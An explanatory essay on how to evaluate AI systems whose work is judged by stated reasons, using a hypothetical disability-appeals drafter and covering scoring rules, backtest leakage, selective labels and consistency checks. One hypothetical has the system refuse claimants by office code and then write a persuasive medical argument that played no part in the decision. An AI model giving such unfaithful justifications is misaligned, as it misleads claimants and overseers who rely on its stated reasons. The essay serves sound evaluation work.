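# Evaluating AI systems whose outputs are judged by their justifications rather than by outcomes

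## What it means to judge a decision by its reasons

Some AI systems produce work that nobody can compare with a known right answer when it arrives, such as draft legal decisions, policy advice, forecasts for the middle of the century and research proposals. People judge such work largely by its *justification*, the reasons stated to show that an output is right. These systems are harder to evaluate than a chess program or a speech transcriber, for which a tester can count won games or wrong words. Psychologists who study human judgment and courts that review officials' decisions have faced the same difficulty, and people who evaluate AI systems can borrow from both.

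A hypothetical AI system drafts decisions on disability benefit appeals. It applies one rule, that a claimant qualifies if her condition prevents work and can be expected to last at least 12 months. This simplifies the American rule. The Social Security Administration's *Definition of Disability* requires an inability to do any substantial paid work because of an impairment that has lasted 12 months or will probably last that long or end in death. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Barnhart v. Walton*, Congress adopted the 12-month period in 1965 to replace a vaguer test of long and indefinite duration, and expected it to keep the programme from paying for short illnesses. The hypothetical rule also omits the real rule's exceptions, such as one for some blind claimants, which the Social Security Administration lists in *Duration Requirement for Disability* (2023).

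One of the system's drafts reads:

> The claimant does not qualify. She is 46, works in a warehouse and currently cannot do her job because of a herniated disc in her lower back. She stopped work in February. Her surgeon operated in March and noted good progress six weeks later. According to the hospital's records, nine in ten patients at this stage return to work within a year of falling ill, so her condition will probably not keep her from work for 12 months.

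Nobody can mark this decision right or wrong on the day the office issues it, partly because the 12 months have not run out. Waiting would solve only part of the problem. The rule's test is what one could expect, and by the draft's own figures one patient in ten stays off work for longer than a year. If the claimant is one of those patients, the forecast may still have been a good one. A refusal can also change the outcome that would test it, since a claimant without money may go back to work in pain. And whether a bad back "prevents work" depends on what counts as work she could do, and two conscientious doctors may disagree about that even when they have all the facts.

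Systems of roughly this sort already exist. In November 2025 the AAA-ICDR (2025), an American body that administers private arbitration, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party, documents-only construction disputes. Its developers trained it on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Human arbitrators revise its outcomes where necessary and authorise each one. Training on past awards can teach such a system what arbitrators decided, but it provides no separate record of what they should have decided.

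### Three questions about one decision

Judging a draft decision involves asking whether the decision is right, whether the reasons support it, and whether those reasons produced it. When a draft is well written, readers may be tempted to merge these questions into a single judgment that it looks right. But the answer to any one of them can be "no" while the answers to the other two are "yes". Here, a decision is right if it applies the rule correctly to the claimant's actual condition on the day, including facts missing from her file.

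Suppose the claimant has an undiagnosed spinal infection that will keep her off work for two years. The refusal is then wrong, even though the surgeon's notes and the recovery figures support it and the system based it on them. Even a careful reader could not find the error from the draft alone.

In a second version of the case, she doesn't have the infection and will be back at work by the autumn, but the system's reasons are different. It refuses the appeal because she missed two physiotherapy appointments, and the draft accurately states this reason. The refusal is right, but missed appointments are almost no evidence of how long a disc takes to heal.

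In the remaining case, the draft is exactly as printed above and the claimant recovers on time, but the system learned from old decisions in which one regional office refused nearly everyone. It refuses whenever that office's code appears on a file, then composes a medical argument to fit. The decision is right and the argument supports it, but the argument played no part in reaching it. A neighbour with a permanent injury and the same office code would also be refused, with equally fluent reasons. This matters to anyone deciding whether to let the system handle the next thousand appeals, because it could wrongly refuse people like the neighbour. For someone who cares only about this claimant, there is a respectable case that a good argument is good however it was produced.

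Different tests help answer these questions. An *outcome test* compares an output, or a prediction drawn from it, with what people observe, such as whether the claimants the system expected to recover within a year did so. A *consistency check* compares a system's answers to related questions to see whether they could all be right. If the system puts the chance of recovery at 70% within six months and 60% within twelve, at least one figure is wrong, and we can tell without waiting a year for the outcome. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. It is separate from the quality of the argument, which is bad in the faithful draft that rests on missed appointments and quite good in the unfaithful draft that hides the office code.

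*Plausibility* is the degree to which stated reasons convince a reader, whether or not they are sound or faithful. The refusal of the woman with the infection and the refusal that depended on the office code have identical wording, so they are equally plausible. Omissions can also make a draft more plausible. According to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported in April on 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that omitted findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. A reader who had only the letter would not have seen that anything was missing. The department says that a trained employee, not software, decides every disability claim, but an employee who works from an incomplete summary would have much the same difficulty noticing what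 it omits.

### Correspondence and coherence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond thought that his colleagues disagreed about how well people judge because they were using different standards. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, reproduces the definitions of these standards from Hammond's 1996 book. Under the *correspondence* standard, a judgment is good if it matches the facts, even if the judge cannot justify it or describe how she reached it. The *coherence* standard instead requires a judgment to fit logic, probability and the judge's other judgments, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers who apply the coherence standard typically set a problem that a statistical model can solve, compare the model's answer with the subject's, and then examine how the subject reached theirs. Hammond added that a test of accuracy may be unavailable "in principle or fact", as it is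 for the benefit office on the day it issues a decision.

Hammond claimed that how competent people seem depends on the standard used to judge them. People tend to look irrational when researchers test them for coherence, but well adapted to their surroundings when the test is for correspondence.

Research on base rates, meaning how common something is in a group, gives an example. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked subjects how likely it was that a man in a short description was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Changing the stated mix of the two professions in his group barely changed the answers, although under Bayes's theorem, the probability rule for combining such information, they should have changed a good deal. Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan (2005) instead let people learn base rates by experience, in a simulation where each correct prediction earned a point. After 200 practice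 trials, the subjects made 100 further predictions without feedback. Those who had practiced with stable base rates chose the response that matched the base rate 56% of the time, compared with 37% for those whose base rates had kept shifting. In a further study, subjects followed the base rate 69% of the time when doing so gave 10% more correct predictions, and 26% of the time when it gave 10% fewer. They used base rates roughly to the extent that doing so helped them predict. The same training did not improve their answers to word problems in a related task, so judging them by those answers alone would have missed the skill they showed in their predictions.

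The benefit system's probabilities can just as easily be coherent but inaccurate. Suppose it gives a group of claimants a 90% chance of recovering within the year and a 10% chance of not recovering. These figures are coherent because they add up to 100%, but they are badly wrong if half the group are still ill when the year ends. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* does, however, report correlations between the two among poker players.

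Dunwoody accepted Hammond's distinction and proposed two amendments. The first splits coherence into whether a person's judgments agree with each other and whether they agree with norms that other people hold, such as the laws of probability. A benefit system could have the first kind of coherence without the second if it treated similar files alike but applied a view of back injuries that no doctor shares. The second amendment adds a third standard, taken from philosophical pragmatism, which is whether a judgment helps to attain the judge's goals. The judgment that best does this is not always the most accurate one. If a benefit authority thinks it much worse to refuse a disabled person than to pay someone who soon recovers, a system that leans towards awards may serve the authority better than one with slightly more accurate forecasts.

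In *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction*, Polonioli (2015) traced how the meanings of "coherence" and "correspondence" had drifted. Hammond used "coherence" for the fit among a person's judgments. Later authors used it for the fit between a judgment and a formal model, and some used it for the readiness to trade one good off against another, which a perfectly consistent person may lack. "Correspondence" had meant empirical accuracy but came to include speed, economy of effort, biological fitness and successful dealings with other people. It also became unclear whether correspondence applies only to beliefs or also to preferences, which cannot be true or false. The original notions were too narrow for what researchers wanted to study, so Polonioli does not blame the drift on carelessness. But because readers could no longer tell what a claim about correspondence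 meant, he recommended replacing both words with a contrast between rule-based rationality (whether behaviour conforms to the relevant norms) and goal-based rationality (whether it achieves the relevant goals).

The complaint is fair, but the remedy suits AI drafts less well. If accuracy is one goal among several, a true forecast and a satisfied public fall into the same category. An evaluator of the benefit system needs to separate them, and can do so by using Hammond's narrow senses of the terms and treating goals as a separate standard, as Dunwoody does.

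AI researchers have added other meanings. Many score text with a *model grader*, a language model that scores another system's output, and "coherence" is a common criterion. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), the grader is instructed to score coherence from 0 to 100 and told that a completely incorrect answer could still get 100. The same prompt describes an answer scoring 100 as free of hallucinations (things the model has made up), which seems to conflict with the first instruction. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), coherence covers readable grammar and connected ideas, and internal contradictions can lower the score even if each claim is true. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses the word in a sense closer to correspondence. An assessor rated the coherence of four language models' reviews of assurance cases, which are structured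 arguments that a system meets its requirements, and the paper takes the good ratings as a sign that the reviews were often factually correct. All four models still sometimes hallucinated, for example by citing elements that the assurance case did not contain. A high coherence score may therefore mean that a text is readable, that it does not contradict itself, or that it is true. The refusal printed above would be readable and free of contradictions with or without the infection.

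### How courts review reasons

Courts judged decisions by their reasons long before anyone graded language models, and American disability appeals are a convenient example because the subject is nearly the same. An administrative law judge, who hears appeals within the agency, decides whether the claimant is disabled, and a federal court may then review that decision. The court must defer to the agency where the evidence would let reasonable people differ, as *Sam K. v. Saul* (2019) explains, but it must also be able to trace how the administrative law judge got from the evidence to the conclusion. Courts usually say that the judge must build "an accurate and logical bridge" between the two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2023) said that she need not mention every piece of evidence but must give some glimpse of her reasoning. Courts use the bridge phrase regularly.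 *Recent Cases of Interest*, from NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives, found at least five cases in a single federal circuit that used it in less than a month of 2024.

A decision can fail this review without anyone finding it wrong. *Demmer v. Barnhart*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, opens by quoting a 2002 appeal ruling that limits the court to the reasons the judge gave, even if the record holds enough evidence for her result. In the same court's *Gerrettie v. Barnhart* (2003), the report concluded that the claim had to go back because officials had missed chances to make a thorough record, but conceded that this "won't necessarily change the outcome". NOSSCR's *A Lesson in Explaining Residual Functional Capacity* describes a more recent case, in which an appeal court vacated a ruling against a claimant named Ginder because the judge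 had not justified her finding that Ginder could do light work.

Courts also run something like a consistency check. The Indiana Lawyer's *Disability benefits denial again remanded after ALJ issues 'inconsistent' ruling* describes one such case. The judge had found that Lothridge had difficulty concentrating, completing tasks and managing stress, but then listed jobs she could do without meaningfully accounting for those difficulties. The appeal court sent the case back. It could identify the inconsistency without deciding whether Lothridge was disabled.

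The number of decisions sent back is therefore a poor measure of the number of wrong ones, because reviewers may uphold a wrong decision that has careful reasons and send back a right one whose reasons have a gap. Counts of procedural errors also need careful reading. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that errors in gathering evidence rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026, while the Department of Veterans Affairs expanded its use of a tool that summarises medical records. These are errors in how officials prepared the claims, so they do not measure how many veterans got the wrong result. The department denies that the tool causes errors, and the fact that errors rose as its use expanded is not enough to show whether it does.

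Reviewing reasons also assumes that the recorded reasons fairly reflect how someone decided. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives reason to doubt this. Examiners who make the first decision on an American disability claim must use a program that takes them through a series of screens and required fields and generates the official explanation from their answers. If the screens leave out a line of argument that the law permits, it never enters the record, and a court has no reason to ask about it. The explanation may then be logically complete even though the form shaped much of it.

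In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court collected several arguments for requiring written reasons even when a court will not check whether the decision is right. Reasons show the parties that someone has weighed the relevant points, help them choose what to do next and make arbitrary decisions less likely. The court also cited an earlier observation that a judge often realizes her first impression was wrong only when she tries to write reasons for it. On this last argument, writing reasons improves decisions because it can still change the result, so the argument does not support reasons written after the decision is fixed.

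Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a Quebec case in which an arbitrator had dismissed a care provider's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because the notice of disagreement came after a 90-day limit. Quebec law forbids a court to set aside an award merely because it is mistaken, and a court deciding whether an award offends public policy must look at the result rather than the reasoning. The court found that the result did not offend public policy, but it annulled the award on procedural grounds. Every legal authority the award cited turned out not to exist, and the court found, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had improperly delegated his power to decide to an AI tool. The court made clear that slight or peripheral use of such a tool would not necessarily invalidate an award.

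The arbitrator gave a trade journal a different account, saying that he had drafted the award from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and had asked the tool only for further authorities, which he did not check. If so, the false citations came after the reasoning and did not affect the result, whereas the court found that the tool had done some of the deciding. The two accounts differ on whether the stated reasons produced the decision, but the printed award is consistent with both.

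## Finding the parts of an output that can be tested against events

Anyone could look up the authorities the Quebec arbitrator cited and find that they did not exist, even though the court could not watch him reason. Most written justifications mix checkable claims like these with others that cannot be checked yet, or at all. An evaluator should therefore first split the output into separate claims and ask what evidence would show each one to be false, and why that evidence might be hard to get.

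In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) automate this for the explanations that language models give with their forecasts. Their program breaks an explanation into individual verifiable claims, sorts them into nine categories and, where the category leaves room for doubt, searches outside sources for the date the claim became public knowledge. It also estimates how much each claim affects the forecast by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims and recording how the forecast changes. An evaluator short of time could use these estimates to decide which claims to check first.

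The refusal of the warehouse worker splits up like this:

| Claim | What would settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon operated in March | The hospital's record of the operation | Now |
| Nine in ten patients at this stage return to work within a year of falling ill | A count of the hospital's past patients | Now, at some expense |
| That figure applies to her (unstated) | The same count, limited to patients who lift things for a living | Now, if there are enough of them |
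| Her condition will probably not keep her from work for 12 months | Whether she and others with the same forecast are back at work after 12 months | From next February |
| Her condition currently prevents work | Partly tests of what she can lift and how long she can sit, partly a view of how much pain a person should work through | Never completely |

Unstated claims are the easiest to miss. If an output applies a return-to-work figure for all back patients to a warehouse worker, it assumes that the figure holds for her. It may not, because desk workers can return to work with back problems that would prevent her from doing her job. Whoever splits the output into claims should list those the argument needs as well as those it states.

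### Why claims resist checking

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about which tasks developers can train AI systems to do, gives examples of things that are easier to check than to produce, and of the reverse. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but researchers would need years to find out whether it is healthy. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. The benefit office has no answer key, and there are five possible reasons, which call for different remedies.

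The simplest obstacle is delay. Waiting until next February to learn whether the claimant is back at work is inconvenient, but people who rely on a forecast for 2060 may die before it can be checked. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on the accuracy of forecasts about threats to humanity's survival comes slowly, and that it is hard to find nearer events that could stand in for the distant ones.

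Other claims can be checked today, but checking them takes work. To confirm the nine-in-ten figure, someone must pull the files of past patients, decide which of them were "at this stage" and find out when each went back to work. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, discusses insurance claims, where labelling one case correctly may take a physician, a lawyer or a senior adjuster, and where the insurer may have to pay for the labelling again when its systems change. Sampling can greatly reduce the work. If the office thoroughly checks a random one in twenty drafts, it can estimate the error rate in all of them. Occasional checking can also be enough to encourage human forecasters to report what they believe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of experts who predict whether ten studies would replicate. With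 the right scoring rule, they do best by stating their true beliefs, as long as there is some chance that researchers will repeat at least one of the studies.

Some statements in an output are about what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently, and waiting won't make them testable because those events never occur. If the office refuses the claim, it cannot learn how the claimant would have fared with the money. Lehmann makes the same point about policy advice, noting that policy-makers are unlikely to get evidence about the option they rejected.

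The person checking may also know less than the system, which is most troublesome with omissions. A clerk can confirm that the draft overlooked an infection once someone points to the blood test, but he cannot confirm from the draft alone that it overlooked nothing. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about whether AI assistants can help human graders, explains that researchers want to test such help on real-world tasks that people cannot judge unaided but that still have a known answer. Such tasks are rare because people usually know the answers only to tasks they can judge. Old cases partly solve this problem, since the claimant's later history may supply an answer that the clerk could not have worked out.

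Finally, there may be no fact that everyone would accept, for example about how much pain the claimant should have to tolerate at work. Helzner warns that a label in a test set may record one reviewer's opinion, a committee's compromise or the local practice of the time. Splitting the claim still helps because it confines the disagreement to one part. If the draft states that she can lift 15 kilograms and she can lift only five, the draft is wrong whatever view one takes of pain. The evaluator has to test the rest in other ways, such as by checking whether the system treats like cases alike.

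### Waiting and scoring

The gold standard for testing claims about future events, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), is to ask the forecaster questions whose outcomes are not yet known, wait for the outcomes and then score the forecasts. The usual score is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The five forecasts below, from the benefit system, each give the chance that a claimant will be off work for at least 12 months.

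| Claimant | Stated chance | Off work for 12 months? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker, herniated disc | 10% | No (0) | 0.01 |
| Driver, broken wrist | 20% | No (0) | 0.04 |
| Teacher, depression | 30% | Yes (1) | 0.49 |
| Cook, heart failure | 70% | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| Roofer, spinal injury | 90% | Yes (1) | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.64 ÷ 5 = 0.128. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecast about the teacher accounts for about three-quarters of the total, because squaring gives large errors more weight. If the system had answered 10% for her, that forecast would have added 0.81 to the total.

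Squaring also means that stating an honest probability gives the best expected score, which is the lowest. If the teacher's real chance was 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while stating 0% gives 0.30 and stating 50% gives 0.25. Plain accuracy, which counts a forecast as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%, lacks this property because it scores any answer from 0% to 49% the same.

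However, Brier scores for different groups of cases are not comparable. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.09 for disc patients, if one in ten stays ill, and 0.25 for a condition from which half recover. A system that handles mostly disc patients will therefore look better than one that handles mostly patients with depression, even if neither has any skill beyond knowing the averages.

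Averaging over a mixture of questions can also hide skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions have a 50% base rate and half concern rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate of the others scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but is moderately good at the others scores about 0.1, and so looks better. They recommend also reporting at least a logarithmic score and calibration, which is whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test. If one disc patient in ten has a long illness, an office that gave every patient a 10% chance of one would be well calibrated but unable to tell which patients needed the money.

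### Testing on past cases

Waiting a year for results on each new version of a system is slow, so evaluators often take old cases, remove everything dated after the original decision and ask the system what happened next. Forecasters call this backtesting. Its major weakness is that the system may get the answer in some way other than by reasoning.

The choice of cases can reveal the answer. If in September the office tests the system on everyone who fell ill this year and whose outcome it already knows, all of them will have recovered, because nobody who fell ill this year can yet have been ill for 12 months. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage, and give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the answers are being marked in 2025 can rule out "yes", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and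 colleagues found similar faults in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. The solution is to use only cases for which every possible answer would be known by now, which for the benefit office means people who fell ill more than a year ago.

Documents can also leak later information. A hospital may add a line to a record in November without changing the record's date, and evaluators will then leave that line in a file that is supposed to end in May. Date-limited web searches have the same problem. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on 827 questions that resolved after three models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorized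 the answers. When the models could use a date-limited search, between 16.7% and 18.5% of the content of their explanations, weighted by its influence on the prediction, came from after the forecast date, compared with less than 1% without search.

The model may also have read about the outcome during training. Claimants' medical histories should not be on the web, but an office that trained its system on old files may have included what happened afterwards. The results of elections, policies and famous lawsuits are widely published. A standard check compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A drop after the cutoff is supposed to show that the model had memorised answers.

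Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check misleads. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which is the pattern auditors take for leakage. They explain this by noting that a model legitimately has more information about the months close to its cutoff than about later ones. They also prove that scores alone cannot separate this legitimate advantage from memorisation. Any set of scores from before the cutoff could come from a model with no leakage, or equally from one that would have given confident wrong answers every time without leakage.

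Even a faint memory of the outcome can inflate a forecasting score considerably. Zhang and Stadie treat a contaminated forecast as a blend of the uncontaminated forecast and the true outcome, with weight *w* on the outcome. The error is then (1 − *w*) times the uncontaminated error, so the squared error is multiplied by (1 − *w*)², and the proportion removed is *w*(2 − *w*). For example, if an uncontaminated forecast would have given a claimant a 10% chance of staying ill, and she did stay ill, its squared error would be 0.81. If half-remembered information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 55%, the squared error falls to about 0.20, a 75% reduction.

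Scores alone are not enough to measure leakage. Evaluators can look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops at once. They can also compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers, to estimate how much of the change is unrelated to leakage. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie detected one case of apparent leakage at a cutoff, but found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had done better on earlier questions.

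How much a model's knowledge of later events affects its score depends on the subject. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to rank shares by their returns over the first half of 2020, as if it were still December 2019, before the Covid pandemic. When the model also had to review its own reasoning for later information, its score fell from 0.704 to 0.602, on a scale where random ranking earns about 0.5. On 100 US Supreme Court cases, the same self-review changed the score only from 0.815 to 0.813. The researchers argue that legal outcomes depend mostly on precedents, statutes and arguments that exist before the ruling. That may be so, but the model also evidently did not remember many of the rulings. The legal score is one minus the Brier score, so answering 50% every time would earn 0.75. A model that remembered the rulings could score much higher.

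### Predictions drawn from the reasons

Even when nobody can test a decision, its reasons may imply something testable. The refusal relies on nine in ten patients returning to work within a year. If that figure is right, about nine of the next ten claimants at the same stage should return in that time. If four or more are still off work a year after falling ill, the figure is probably wrong, because a result like that would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries if the figure were right. Similarly, if a policy memo recommends lower bus fares because they will draw commuters out of their cars, more people should be riding buses within months. That can be checked even if nobody can ever isolate the effect on the city's economy.

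Bad reasons yield predictions too. If missed physiotherapy appointments really are a sign that someone will recover soon, patients who missed appointments should have gone back to work earlier than those who attended, and the office can check this in old files.

Some predictions are too safe to be worth making. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs a model grader to prefer questions on which further research would change the forecast, and whose answers are not almost certain in advance. "The claimant will see a doctor again this year" would be a poor choice. A useful prediction should also turn out wrong if the reason given is false. The claimant's return to work in the autumn would be consistent with the medical argument, but equally consistent with a system that refuses everyone from her regional office. The system's decision on the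 neighbour with the permanent injury would be a better test, because the medical argument implies an award for him and the office code implies a refusal.

An early prediction can come true even when the final conclusion is wrong. The claimant may be lifting light boxes by July, as the draft's reasoning would suggest, and still be unable to work a full warehouse shift in February.

### Outcomes seen only for some people

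The office periodically reviews the people it pays, so it finds out whether they have recovered, but the people it refuses may never contact it again. Outcomes are *selectively observed* when an earlier decision determines which of them anyone sees. Researchers often call this the problem of selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes, and an employer, who sees job performance only for the people he hires. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody can learn whether he would have turned up or committed another crime.

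The bias can be large. Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims, granting 400 and refusing 600. The office later finds that 320 of the 400 were unable to work for 12 months, so the system appears to be 80% accurate. If 540 of the refused claimants recovered within the year, its accuracy over all 1,000 claims is 86%. If only 300 did, it is 62%. If the office knows nothing about the people it refused, it can be sure only that the accuracy is between 32% and 92%.

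The visible accuracy can rise as the system gets worse. A system that granted only the 100 most obvious claims might be right about 98 of them while refusing hundreds of disabled people the office never hears about again.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the records contain everything relevant. If the office has always refused a certain kind of claim, for example, there are no observed cases of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using decisions on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable where the experts are good, but the officials in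 the regional office that refused nearly everyone also agreed with one another, so the method could preserve their mistakes.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on differences between officials instead. When officials receive files almost at random, the lenient officials' awards show what happened to people whom strict officials would have refused. Suppose a strict official grants 400 of 1,000 claims, and 320 of those claimants turn out to be disabled for the year. A lenient colleague with 1,000 similar files grants 700, and 420 of those claimants turn out to be disabled. If she grants every type of claim that he does, her 300 extra awards include about 100 disabled people, so he is wrongly refusing about a third of the claims on which they differ. Neither official's awards provide information about the 300 claims that both would refuse.

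Officials may also act on things that are not in the file, such as how a claimant gets out of a chair. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who see more than the algorithm does, and derives a range of possible results for that case. It obtains a single figure only by assuming, among other things, that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded information.

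The most direct remedy is to find out what happened to the claimants who were refused. If the office traced a random 200 of the 600, by telephone or through earnings records, it could estimate the system's overall accuracy to within about four percentage points, instead of the 60-point range it had before. It would still not know what would have happened to those people if they had received the benefit.

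### How much outcomes can show

Even with complete records, it takes many outcomes to detect a modest improvement. Suppose that one system is right in 80% of cases and a new version in 85%. The office wants a test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (80% power). The number of resolved cases it needs for each system is roughly

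*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power, the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. If the office learns the outcome of only three claims in ten, it needs about 3,000 decisions from each system.

Running both versions on the same files can save effort, because only the files on which exactly one version is right affect the comparison. If the new version corrects the old one in 10% of cases and introduces a mistake in 5%, about 470 shared files are enough to detect the improvement.

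These calculations also assume that claimants' outcomes are independent. A recession that closed warehouses could keep many recovered claimants out of work at once. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem with political forecasts, where a single election affects the answers to many questions. A forecaster who assumes one winner may rank first by luck. They advise testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date.

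If it takes 900 cases to tell two decent systems apart, one case is very little evidence of which is better. People still tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck made the difference, a tendency psychologists call *outcome bias*. In Helzner's example, an insurer sends a claim that looks routine to ordinary handling, and the claim becomes serious for reasons nobody could have anticipated. Another insurer might mishandle a claim that happens to end well. Labeling these decisions by outcome would count the sensible one as wrong and the careless one as right.

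One claimant's outcome is weak evidence about a system. Suppose the refusal came from either a careful system or a careless one, and the office considers the two equally likely. Both state a 10% chance of long illness, but the real chance is 10% for the careful system's claimants and 30% for the careless system's. If the claimant recovers, the probability that the careful system wrote the refusal rises from 50% to only 56%, because most of the careless system's claimants recover as well. If she stays ill, it falls to 25%. The bad outcome is stronger evidence, but it would still be rash to scrap a system because of it. Anyone who reviews the reasoning in an old draft should do so without knowing what happened to the claimant, so that the outcome does not bias the review.

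### Scoring against other people's answers

Some questions will never have an outcome to check answers against, or will have one too late to be useful. Researchers have tried to score answers to these questions by comparing them with other people's answers. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such schemes, most of which are meant to reward honesty more than any other strategy.

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match, which rewards each of them for giving the answer the other will probably give. Lehmann points out that someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will do better to write "lynx" if she doubts that her partner knows the species.

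Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) deals with this problem by asking respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* explains that the predictions reveal what people know about other people's knowledge, and lists applications to medical diagnosis, chess, artistic judgment and political forecasting. The scheme gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 doctors read the warehouse worker's file and 30 of them answer that her condition prevents work, when the typical prediction was 20. Each "yes" scores the logarithm of 30/20, about 0.41, and each "no" scores the logarithm of 70/80, about −0.13. Respondents also score points for accurate predictions. A doctor who believes "yes" can treat her own opinion as some evidence that others hold it too, so she should expect "yes" to be more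 common than the average doctor predicts. Answering honestly therefore gives her the highest expected score, provided that the others are honest.

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters try to predict the forecasts of another group. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives the intuition that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to settle on. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, found that people who used the method were as accurate as people scored against real events, and both did better than a control group. According to Lehmann's account, the experiment had 1,284 participants, recruited online, and ten forecasting tasks. A second study used the method to estimate how various policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, a question that events can never fully answer because a country cannot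 both adopt a policy and do without it.

These results are encouraging, but Lehmann notes that the participants predicted a separate team of "superforecasters" rather than each other. The superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasting, and the researchers scored them against true outcomes. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method works when nobody involved is scored against outcomes. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for schemes of this sort is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet for science, policy or business. He attributes much of this to the schemes' complexity, since an incentive has no effect on people who do not understand it.

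Complexity may matter less when the respondents are language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model by how much its answer helps an expert predict other models' answers, and reports that the method resists deception.

None of these schemes reliably catches an error that everyone shares. If all 100 doctors on the panel wrongly believe that disc surgery rules out a spinal infection, and they all answer "no" and predict that everyone else will too, each earns the logarithm of 100/100, which is zero. The scores don't reveal the error, because the truth serum is designed to elicit honest answers, and these answers are honest. Reciprocal scoring can be worse, because a forecaster who knows about the infection but expects the other group to overlook it earns more by ignoring it too.

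Adding more respondents does not remove a shared error either. If a shared mistake makes every estimate of the claimant's chance of recovery 15 points too high, and each estimate also has a random error of typically 10 points, averaging 25 estimates cuts the random error to 2 points but leaves the shared error at 15. Language models are especially prone to shared errors because many of them learn from the same text. Five models trained on the regional office's old decisions could all agree that its claimants do not qualify. Lehmann advises against scoring people by each other's answers when those answers can be compared directly with the truth. The office could make that comparison by finding out what happened to some of the people it refused.

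## Running consistency checks

Before the benefit office has traced anyone, it can compare the system's answers with one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a general way to do this when nobody can mark the answers themselves. The tester looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong. For example, Argentina cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster gives 40% instead, a tester can detect the inconsistency without knowing anything about football.

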